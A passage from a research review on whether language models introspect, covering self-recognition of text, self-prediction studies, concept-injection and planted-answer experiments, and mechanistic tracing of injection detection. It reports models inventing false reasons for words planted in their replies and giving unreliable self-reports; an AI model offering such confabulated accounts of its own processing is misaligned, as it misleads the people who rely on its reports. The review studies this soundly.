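times as probable. A model that answered "mine" whenever a text was this probable would often be right without any memory of writing it. It would be answering the question "Would I write this?" and not "Did I write this?" This is the equivalent, for text, of working a choice out again.

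The clue can also mislead. Let p stand for the model's own probabilities and q for another writer's. The model's average surprise per token is then

own text: H(p)

other writer's text: H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) measures how unpredictable a writer is even to a reader who knows their habits perfectly. D measures the extra surprise caused by the mismatch between the model's predictions and those habits. A writer who sticks to stock phrases has a low H(q), so their text can be more predictable to the model than the model's own text.

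*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries with human ones while controlling for length. Ministral-3-8B mostly found the human summaries more probable than its own, so picking the more probable summary as its own would usually have been wrong. A simple classifier using the models' activations could still separate machine summaries from human ones, even when the texts were very short. The activations must therefore carry information about a text's origin beyond its probability. But the classifier may have learned to detect machine writing in general, and its success doesn't show that a model uses this information when asked who wrote a text.

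G. and Lindsey found that models with chat training predict the next token more confidently when they read their own text than when they read another model's, even when all the models played a pirate or a scientist. Llama-3.1-70B's predictions were most confident when it had written the text in its default assistant role and was reading it in the same role. G. and Lindsey suggest that the probability of the text and the model's familiarity with such text from training both contribute. Both factors would also make a fresh copy of the model more confident.

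In most of these experiments, researchers collected the texts in one request and asked a fresh copy of the model about them in another, so the model could not have remembered writing them.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behavior better than other models can learn to predict it. In one example, a model completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate request, the researchers ask the model for the second character of the answer it would give to that prompt. The correct reply is "u", and the model has to give it without writing out its reasoning. Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking option.

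The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of such facts about itself, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. They then tested both on new sets of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-4o's greater overall ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't help it much.

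In a further test, the researchers trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own answers on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered. They did not teach it any new predictions about itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about its earlier answers, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

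Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Its early layers might work out that it would say "Fuji", and later layers might then extract the second letter, "u". This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A model can hardly compose a whole story before producing its first token. Models also did not always have an advantage over other models on short answers. Llama predicted whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its own answer with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

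### An outsider that is nearly the same model

Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because no other model is as similar to Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for an advantage beyond similarity in 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured a model's preference directly:

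Δ_direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured its preference between the two answers in the same way to get Δ_meta. Some of the models were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training had started from. If model A has privileged access, its Δ_meta should match its own Δ_direct better than it matches a near-twin's.

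A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, with a correlation of 0.32 between similarity and match. But once the researchers controlled for similarity, being the same model brought no further advantage. The result was the same when models had to choose the better next word. That test included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer couldn't explain agreement between models.

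This weakens Binder and colleagues' evidence but doesn't overturn it. In the grammar test, the correlation between the models' statements and their own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, so there was little self-knowledge to compare. Song, Mahowald and Hu also did not train models to predict themselves. To show that similarity explains the earlier result, someone would have to train a model very similar to Llama on Llama's answers. If models predict themselves by simulation, that model should predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, because it could simulate Llama by simulating itself.

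*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how each would behave if a prompt changed. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did when trained on the same claims. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with those of an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, which received the same record of their behaviour. The analyst's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the models' later behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

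*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence that models know their own choices better than other models do. The researchers replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. But the replacements came only from other model families, so explanations from a more similar model might have been just as useful.

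*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own internal features from fewer examples than Qwen3-8B needed to learn to describe them. Singh and colleagues attribute such results to the models' construction, because Llama already processes activations in its own format, while Qwen first has to learn how Llama's activations correspond to its own. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models can solve standard tests of describing another model's internal states without access to those states.

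### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) argues that leading models have privileged access even without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items covering four tasks, and models must answer without first reasoning in writing. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its own answer, such as the third. In another, it predicts what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In a third, it identifies which of several similar questions led to an answer it gave. In the fourth, it guesses a secret word from clues that another copy of it wrote.

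On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The comparison is less demanding than Binder and colleagues' because the other models received no training on the model they had to predict. They could only base their predictions on how they would answer themselves. This works poorly when models answer differently, and Naphade and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which they do.

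The scores on individual tasks are also less consistent. The results table lists ten models and a separate row labelled "Self Introspection". That row is above the ten-model average for predicting words (54.6% against 52.3%) and dilemmas (68.7% against 62.5%), but below it for identifying questions (39.1% against 43.4%) and slightly below it for guessing from clues. It isn't clear how this row relates to the others, but its scores don't suggest an advantage on every task.

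The dilemma task also includes a comparison within a single model. Naphade and colleagues collected a model's decisions after reasoning, its immediate decisions, and its immediate predictions of what it would decide after reasoning. They measured how far a distribution r was from the reasoned distribution p with

KL(p‖r) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / r_i)

Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time after reasoning. An immediate decision that gives A 50% is at a distance of 0.19 from the reasoned decisions, while a prediction that gives A 70% is at a distance of 0.03. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate decisions were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before it reasons.

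Their analysis of attention suggests another explanation. In Qwen3-32B, the immediate decision and the prediction diverged at layer 60, where the last token's attention spread more widely over the dilemma when the model was predicting. In the example they show, the last token's attention to itself fell from 0.059 to 0.008. Applying the prediction's attention pattern to the immediate decision reproduced 23.9% of the shift between A and B. They call this "attention diffusion" and suspect that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

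If so, asking for a prediction made the model consider the dilemma more carefully, as it would when reasoning. It could do this without consulting anything about itself. The researchers could check by asking the model what a careful person would decide, without mentioning the model's own future answer. If its reply was then just as close to the reasoned decision, the improvement would be in its judgment of the dilemma, not its self-knowledge.

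### Reporting what mattered in a choice

Models may know the reasons behind their choices as well as the choices themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who was choosing between condos, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

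score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x is how much of a feature an option has and w is the character's weight for it. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 such choices without showing them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked the model in separate requests how heavily it weighed each feature.

The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original versions of the models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for preferences the researchers had not instilled. The highest correlation Plunkett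 and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

The models made no choices in the conversation where they reported their weights, so they were not reading a record of their choices. But training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes without examining how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether the models introspected. Naphade and colleagues show that training can have such a side effect. They trained Qwen3-8B to respond to prompts with arbitrary words, and it also became better at answering the question "What will my first word likely be?"

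Plunkett and colleagues didn't include an outside model. But as Singh and colleagues point out, anyone who can sample a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, as Plunkett's team did.

### Why a good prediction is not a memory

A model that can predict its own choices has grounds for rejecting a false account of one. If it knows it nearly always prefers high ceilings, it can doubt the claim that it picked the condo with low ones. It does this by working the choice out again, and Binder and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can do so without first writing the choice down. Their experiment retraining GPT-4o also shows the method's weakness. The retrained model's predictions followed its new behaviour, which was correct for a question about what it would do now. The same method would often have given the wrong answer about what it chose before the retraining.

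Models can also learn to predict how likely they are to give each answer. Binder and colleagues found that, with training, Llama could predict the odds of its own answers to within about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the outsider. But as with the 60/40 choice between A and B, a model couldn't work out even from exact odds which answer it gave on a particular occasion.

A fresh copy of the model would compute the same odds. An experiment could show that a model remembers its choice only if the model identified that choice better than a fresh copy given the same text. In an ordinary chat, both would compute the same internal states, so the test requires states that the text alone would not produce.

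## Altering a model's internal state before a planted answer

An experimenter can add numbers to a model's activations while it reads, putting it in a state that the text alone would not produce. If the model then gives a different account of its past, the text can't be the cause, because every word is the same as before.

### Making and injecting a concept vector

The numbers usually form a concept vector, which represents a concept such as bread. Lindsey made such vectors for Claude models by asking, for example, "Tell me about bread" and recording the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Those activations represent much besides bread, such as the fact that a user has asked for information. To remove what such requests have in common, Lindsey's method subtracts the average for 100 other words, from "desks" to "enigmas":

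v_bread = h(bread) − (1/100) Σ_w h(w)

Here h(w) stands for the activations after "Tell me about w". Concept injection adds the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads a different text:

h′_t = h_t + α v_bread

The experimenter chooses the token positions t and the strength α. Suppose a position had only three activations instead of thousands, with the values (0.2, 1.0, −0.5), and the vector was (0.5, 0, 0.3). At strength 4, the injection would change the activations to (2.2, 1.0, 0.7). This doesn't affect the layers below, but the layers above use the altered values, and later tokens can attend to the results.

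When such a vector is recorded, the user has just mentioned bread and the model is about to talk about it. The vector may therefore represent bread as a topic of the conversation, an intention to say something about bread, or both.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In the planted-answer experiment, a user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word it thinks about when it reads the line. Lindsey writes a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Normally the model replies that it was an accident.

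In a second version, Lindsey keeps the conversation the same but adds the "bread" vector at the tokens of the sentence. The model now says more often that it meant to say "bread", and it invents a reason why the word came to mind. In one of Lindsey's two examples from Claude Opus 4.1, the invented reason is plausible and the model sticks to it. In the other, the "bread" example, the model recognises that its reason is bizarre and backs down.

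The model processes a conversation that already contains the planted word, and the injection alters its internal states at the sentence before that word. Lindsey calls this a retroactive injection, but it does not change an earlier run of the model.

To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random sentence-word pairs and let the model write up to 20 tokens in reply. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply said the word was intended. The "apology rate" is the share of replies that call the word an accident. A reply that first says the word was intended and then retracts that claim, like the one about bread, does not count as an apology, so the measure favors finding an effect.

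The paper graphs the apology rates but does not state the percentages. In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept lowered the rate significantly within a limited range of layers, and the effect was strongest just over halfway through the network. A layer about two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best when the model had to report an injected thought, was ineffective here.

Many Claude models showed reductions, with the largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. For this comparison, Lindsey took each model's largest reduction across all layers and strengths, which can produce an apparent effect by chance. Suppose a model apologises 90% of the time whatever an experimenter injects, and the experimenter tries ten layers at five strengths, with 50 trials per combination. The lowest of the 50 apology rates will typically be about 80%, which looks like a ten-point reduction. Lindsey partly offsets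 this by using the lower of two baselines, but the small reductions in the other models are still weak evidence.

### What the controls rule out

Injecting an unrelated concept at the sentence tests whether any disturbance would make a model accept the planted word. The matching concept lowered the apology rate more than unrelated concepts did, so the effect depended on which concept was injected.

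This control also helps with an objection to the method in general. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman point out that Lindsey usually had to multiply the vectors by two to four before models detected anything, so the models might have reacted to unusually large activations. If only size mattered, an unrelated vector at the same strength should have had much the same effect in the planted-answer test.

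Thompson and colleagues also suspect that an injected concept creates a plan to talk about that concept, and that the model says whatever lets it do so. Claiming to have meant "bread" would let it keep talking about bread. But in another control, Lindsey injected the concept into the user's question after the planted word, closer to the model's reply. That should have encouraged talk of bread at least as much, yet apologies did not fall by a similar amount.

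The injection may only have made the planted "bread" less surprising when the model read it. The timing control doesn't rule this out, because an injection at the sentence can change how the model processes the word, but one after the word comes too late to do so.

For the last control, Lindsey asked the model to repeat the sentence during the same kind of injection and counted only exact copies. Opus 4.1 could still do this at moderate strengths, so the injection hadn't overwritten the words. But it may have changed how the model processed their meaning. An injection halfway through the network leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and Lindsey suggests that models may use early layers to copy text. A model could therefore copy the line about the painting exactly while its later layers represented a scene with bread in it.

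The wording of the question also limits the experiment. The model can answer that it "meant to say that" or that it said it by accident, but both answers assume that the model said it. A model that apologises for "bread" is accepting blame for a word someone else wrote. The experiment therefore measures whether a model considers a word intended, while Wang and colleagues asked more directly whether planted text was the model's own.

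### A stored intention or a better fit

Lindsey describes two ways for a model to judge whether it meant a word. It could ignore its earlier states and work out from the text what it would have said, or it could consult a representation of what it had been about to say. Attention could carry out the second kind of check by comparing a query that represents the planted word with keys that represent the intended one, and a poor match would lead to an apology. Lindsey concludes that some models, particularly Opus 4 and 4.1, consult their earlier states, but adds that the representation they use could be anything between the raw text and a fully formed intention.

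The experiment supports the claim that the activations at the sentence influence the later judgment, but it gives less support to the claim that those activations hold an intention. One sentence in the experiment was "Fresh bread was baking in the oven." A model that found "bread" as its answer to that line would have little reason to apologise, even with no memory of intending the word, because bread obviously fits the sentence. Injecting "bread" into a sentence about a painting could have the same effect by making the sentence seem to involve bread when the model works the choice out again.

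The simplest version of the intention account has trouble explaining the difference between layers. In a separate experiment, Lindsey made the same request and injected concepts at the sentence in the same way, but let the model answer freely. Opus 4.1 often named the injected concept, and it was best at naming concepts while still copying sentences correctly when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Presumably, injecting "bread" there gave the model a strong tendency to say the word. Yet when "bread" was already the planted answer, injecting at that layer didn't make the model accept it as intended.

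A defender of the intention account could reply that the checking happens below that layer, where a later injection can't reach it. This is quite possible, but the model would then be checking something that forms before its final leaning towards a word. That could be a preliminary intention or the topic of the sentence.

### How to separate them

A simple control would put the concept in the text instead of the activations, for example by adding "There was bread on the table" before the line about the painting. If apologies for "bread" fell as much as they do under injection, the word's good fit with the context would be enough to explain the original result.

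But the added sentence would also make the model more likely to answer "bread" itself, so the experimenter would have to measure that probability too. The most useful text would mention bread but lead the model to give a different answer. For example, after "The baker dropped the bread when the tiger walked in", a model might nearly always answer "tiger". A planted "bread" would then fit the sentence even though the model would rarely have produced it.

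Experimenters must change the activations to tell a stored leaning from one that the model works out again. Lindsey injected concepts at the sentence, but the leaning that determines the next word is at the last position before the answer. They could push only that last position towards "bread" and leave the sentence's states unchanged.

| Test | The word only has to fit | The model works the choice out again | The model consults a stored leaning |
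|---|---|---|---|
| The text mentions bread, but the model would say "tiger" | Accepts "bread" | Disowns "bread" | Disowns "bread" |
| Only the last position before the answer leans towards "bread" | Disowns "bread" | Disowns "bread" | Accepts "bread" |

The second test needs a better vector, because an ordinary concept vector might add bread as a topic as well as a leaning toward saying the word. The experimenter could collect prompts that all mention bread, only some of which lead the model to say "bread", and subtract the average activations for the prompts that don't from the average for those that do. The resulting vector would contain less of the topic and more of the leaning.

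Even clear evidence of a stored leaning would not show that the model remembers a choice, because the model never chose a word in Lindsey's experiment.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a cleaner test of intention in much simpler systems, small trained agents that send a token and receive an echo of it. On some trials, the researchers forced an agent to send a different token from the one it intended, and the echo matched what it had sent. On others, the agent sent the intended token but received a false echo, much like the Swedish speakers who heard the wrong word through their headphones. Each change shifted the agent's next response by 0.141. An agent that compared the echo with what it had sent would have reacted only to the false echo, so these agents must have compared it with what they intended. Forcing a different token had no effect when the researchers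 also removed the echo.

Nobody can copy this design exactly in a chat model, because the token the model produces is also the record it later reads. But the comparison shows that the planted-answer experiment lacks a way to change the intention without changing the meaning of the surrounding text.

### The nearest test on another model

In the closest follow-up to the planted-answer experiment, G. and Lindsey replaced the cached states of the user's request in Llama-3.1-70B, which changed whether the model classified its answer as prefilled. The replacement made the model wrongly classify its own answer as prefilled on all eight topics, but on only five when they applied it from the first word of the answer.

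They also provide evidence that the model has something like an intention it could consult. When they sampled 50 answers to each open request, such as "Think of a food", the chat model's answers covered far fewer topics than those of the version without chat training. The topic was therefore largely fixed before the chat model's first word. But the replacement states also carried a different request, so the verdict need not depend on that intention.

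In one example, the model correctly answered "prefilled" and explained that a phrase was "slightly more elaborate than my typical language". Yet the replacement could reverse such verdicts without changing the wording, so a model's explanation of how it detected a planted answer may be as unreliable as its explanation of why it said "bread".

Other replication attempts concern the test in which models report injected thoughts. *Introspection or entropy?* extends that test to 14 open models, and *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials.

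### Finding a concept in the earlier conversation

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, could detect a concept injected earlier in a conversation. They injected one of nine concepts into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a user's message and a fixed reply. They then stopped injecting and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

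The text was identical with and without an injection, so any difference had to come from the cached states of the earlier messages.

With no background information, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how later tokens can draw on cached states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Balanced accuracy was about 70%.

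Injection did not make the model say yes to everything. The model's answers to plain factual questions moved by less than 0.2 points, and random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had little effect in most conditions. But its answers to questions that often confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than its answer to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from injection changing answers the model was unsure of.

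The model also showed little ability to identify what the researchers had done to it. When they included the same document but falsely said they had retrained its weights, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, better than with the true description. It did equally well when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless Latin filler. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the model could answer that question from the lingering influence of the concept itself, without detecting that anyone had altered its states.

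Larger models responded differently to the same document. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% with it, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 75% to 38%, largely because it now reported an injection in 97% of the cases without one.

### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined Qwen-32B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" first changed around layer 48, several layers above the injection, and approached 100% between layers 58 and 62. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply, so the model's most likely answer could still be "no".

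The late layers also contained information about which concept it was. In a separate test, the model had to identify the concept by its number in a list that the researchers reshuffled, so a mere tendency to say "love" would not have produced the right digit. They measured how much the answers revealed with mutual information:

MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here i is the injected concept and j is the model's answer. The result is 0 if the answers are unrelated to the concepts, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model identifies all nine concepts perfectly. At layer 62, the informative document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt reached 1.66 bits.

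The model's success was very uneven across concepts. With the informative document, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when it was the injected concept, but "programming" also averaged 43% across all nine injected concepts. "Bread" got 0.2% whether or not it was the injected concept. So the cached states carried specific information about some concepts, which a general signal that something was wrong would not provide.

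Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for why the signal fades, none of which they tested. Training on human feedback may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, ordinary text may make such claims seem unlikely, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". The logit lens doesn't establish their description of the model as knowing about the injection while denying it. The last layers are also part of the model's computation, and they may be either correcting a premature "yes" or suppressing a true one.

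Still, a model's "no" is poor evidence that its earlier states had no effect. An experimenter who only asks the model whether it meant to say "bread" could miss a difference that would show up in its activations.

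## Whether models monitor their states or only notice something odd

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took their question about injected thoughts from an experiment by Lindsey, who told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered. To succeed, the model had to say coherently that it detected a thought, do so before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", and only then realised that the word was out of place, which it could have worked out by reading its own reply.

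At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. With nothing injected, the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is too low for luck to explain the 20%, even though Lindsey picked the best of many settings. Some model versions trained to avoid refusals had high false-alarm rates, and models without chat training could not tell injected trials from untouched ones.

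The text before the answer is the same on every trial, so a difference in the first words of the answer must come from the activations. The test therefore meets the privileged-access requirement by design. Showing that a "yes" comes from monitoring is harder, because the injection must not simply make the model say yes to everything, and the model must be responding to a change in its own processing. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual whenever someone has altered its activations and normal otherwise. A high score therefore can't show whether the model detects the alteration or only that something is unusual.

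### Saying yes to everything

Lindsey tested for a general bias toward saying yes by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 didn't say yes any more often than usual. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, fails this check. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama while it read a sentence, then asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. They counted any rise in the score for "YES" relative to "NO" as a detection. With the strongest injections in the lowest layer, accuracy on this measure was 97.3%.

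They then made the same injections before questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. "YES" gained 3.22 points on these questions and 3.19 on the question about injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two gains had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a bias towards yes. The model would still have answered no to the question about injection in most cases. "YES" trailed "NO" by 3.96 points without an injection and by 0.77 with one, and a gap of 0.77 gives "YES" a probability of about 32% if those are the only two answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in small open models.

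Larger models show a narrower bias. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and injections had little effect on most of 20 unrelated questions. But injections more often led Qwen to give false answers to questions that resembled the test question. Under one strong injection, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes in 16% of its coherent answers. At the injection layers that produced these results, Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it accepted either claim. At many other layers, it reported injections into a different model as often as injections into itself, though it had no evidence about the other model.

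A bias towards yes explains the results for small models but not all of the results for larger ones. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, it can't explain two other findings by Hahami and colleagues, because a general push towards "YES" wouldn't help a model choose between sentences. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers.

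### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lindsey counted a detection only when the model also named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of injections and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. It had no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. Llama detected 4% to 32% of injections, with no false alarms in 50 trials.

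When a model correctly names an injected concept, the name may not come from detection at all, because the injection itself makes the model more likely to say that word. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the concept far less when the injection had been in a middle or late layer. In many replies, Qwen's first word already showed whether it had detected something, but it named a concept only later. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to have registered that something had happened, guessed "apple", and named the right concept only when the continuing injection made that word more likely.

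Another version of the experiment replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word, so that its turn read "Bread." for no apparent reason. When the same concept was also injected, this change helped Qwen name the concept more than it helped Qwen detect the injection. At one layer, correct naming rose from 6% to 24%. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, so the odd word alone was not enough to make either model report an injection.

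Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense something real and then make up an account of what it was. They had earlier argued for a stronger claim, that the models had direct access to their states, because at some layers Qwen reported injections into itself more often than into another model. But the question about the other model was much longer. When they made the question about Qwen itself equally long, the rate fell to about the same level as for the other model, and they lost confidence in the argument.

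### Prompts that imitate an injection

Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they put sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" before the question. If models detect changes to their activations specifically, they should not report an injection on these trials. The table shows how often three models reported one when they had to choose between "injection" and "no injection".

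| Model | Nothing changed | Concept injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also wrongly reported injections after many of the prompts. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything, so it never showed Lindsey's effect.

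In these trials, "injection" was also the only answer that let a model report any interference. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, and the models still failed to separate the two reliably. Their answers weren't always uninformative, though. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B said "injection" on 40% of injected trials, 17% of prompt-only trials and 12% of untouched ones. If each kind of trial is equally common, its "injection" answers were right

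40.2 / (40.2 + 17.3 + 11.7) = 58%

of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Its "prompt manipulation" answers were right only 32% of the time. Results varied widely between concepts, and with the main wording the model performed near chance.

These results show that a model's claim to detect an injection is poor evidence that one occurred. They are weaker evidence about how models detect real injections, because two different processes could produce the same answer. A model that reads "You are obsessed with sushi" can report interference from the text alone, but on an injected trial the text contains nothing to report. The prompts were also stronger than the injections, since the prompts contained strong orders while Gemma barely noticed the injections.

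Singh and colleagues note that a system could monitor its own states without knowing whether a prompt or a researcher had caused them, so they don't conclude that the models lack introspection. A person can likewise notice that they keep thinking about sushi without knowing that an advertisement gave them the idea. Conversely, a model could learn to distinguish injections from prompts by some telltale sign, without representing its states as its own. The third option therefore tests whether a model can identify the cause of an unusual state, which is a narrower ability than monitoring.

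### Labels that the text gives away

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tried to avoid asking models about "thoughts" at all. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to control it. The researchers recorded a model's activations h as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and computed a score

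s = w · h

for each sentence, where w is a direction in the activations. They labelled each sentence according to whether its score was high or low. The model then saw labelled examples and had to predict the labels of new sentences. It could do this for some directions, particularly those with a clear meaning, and Ji-An and colleagues call the set of directions a model can report or control its "metacognitive space".

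However, a direction with a clear meaning also describes the text. If w separates moral from immoral behaviour, the model can learn from the examples that one label means "immoral" and label the new sentence without monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by scrambling the moral labels before they computed the direction. The new direction still described the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. For other directions, a simple classifier given only the input to the first layer matched or beat the model.

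Singh and colleagues found the same problem with a test in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). The prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by claiming that someone who had worked in Paris had worked in London. The model had to predict, on a three-step scale, how strongly its activations represented each answer. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the learned answer and 42% about the contradicting one. A classifier given only two of the names involved scored up to 57% and 50%. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also altered the activations without changing the text, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that a model working from the names would react in the same way, because altering the activations changes its representation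 of the names.

The scrambled labels don't prove that models lack access to their states. People can report hunger, but they presumably couldn't report the combined activity of a thousand randomly chosen neurons. A fair test needs a state that has meaning for the model but can't be inferred from the text, and injection can provide one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tests control in a similar way, with a target that an outside observer can't recover, and concludes that earlier positive results don't rule out superficial mechanisms.

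### From an injection to a "yes"

Critics of the injected-thought test have mostly compared models' answers under different conditions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens inside Gemma-3-27B between the injection and the answer. In the main setting, with injections at layer 37 of 62, the model detected about 39% of injections and had no false alarms.

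Macar and colleagues first looked for simpler explanations. One, suspected by Thompson and colleagues, is that the model claims to detect something so that it can talk about the concept. But when the instructions rewarded detection and penalised any mention of a concept, the model still detected a moderate share of injections without false alarms. Another is that some concept vectors point in a direction that promotes "yes". If w is that direction and v is the injected vector, the push towards "yes" is w · v. Injecting −v would then push equally hard towards "no", so v and −v could never both trigger detection. Macar and colleagues built such opposite vectors from pairs of concepts that the model often detected, for instance "bread" minus "justice" and "justice" minus "bread". But in 23% of these pairs, both vectors triggered detection.

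To find the parts responsible, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as many features, each tied to a recognisable pattern. Two groups of features stood out:

- Evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others to interjections and changes of topic.
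- Gates, from layer 45 upwards, promote the answer "No". They are most active when nothing has happened, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

An injection therefore activates many evidence carriers, which together reduce the gates' activity, and the model stops defaulting to "No". When Macar and colleagues reset the gates on injected trials to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injected-trial values on trials without an injection, the model reported injections up to 25% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. No small set of carriers was essential, because there are hundreds of thousands of them.

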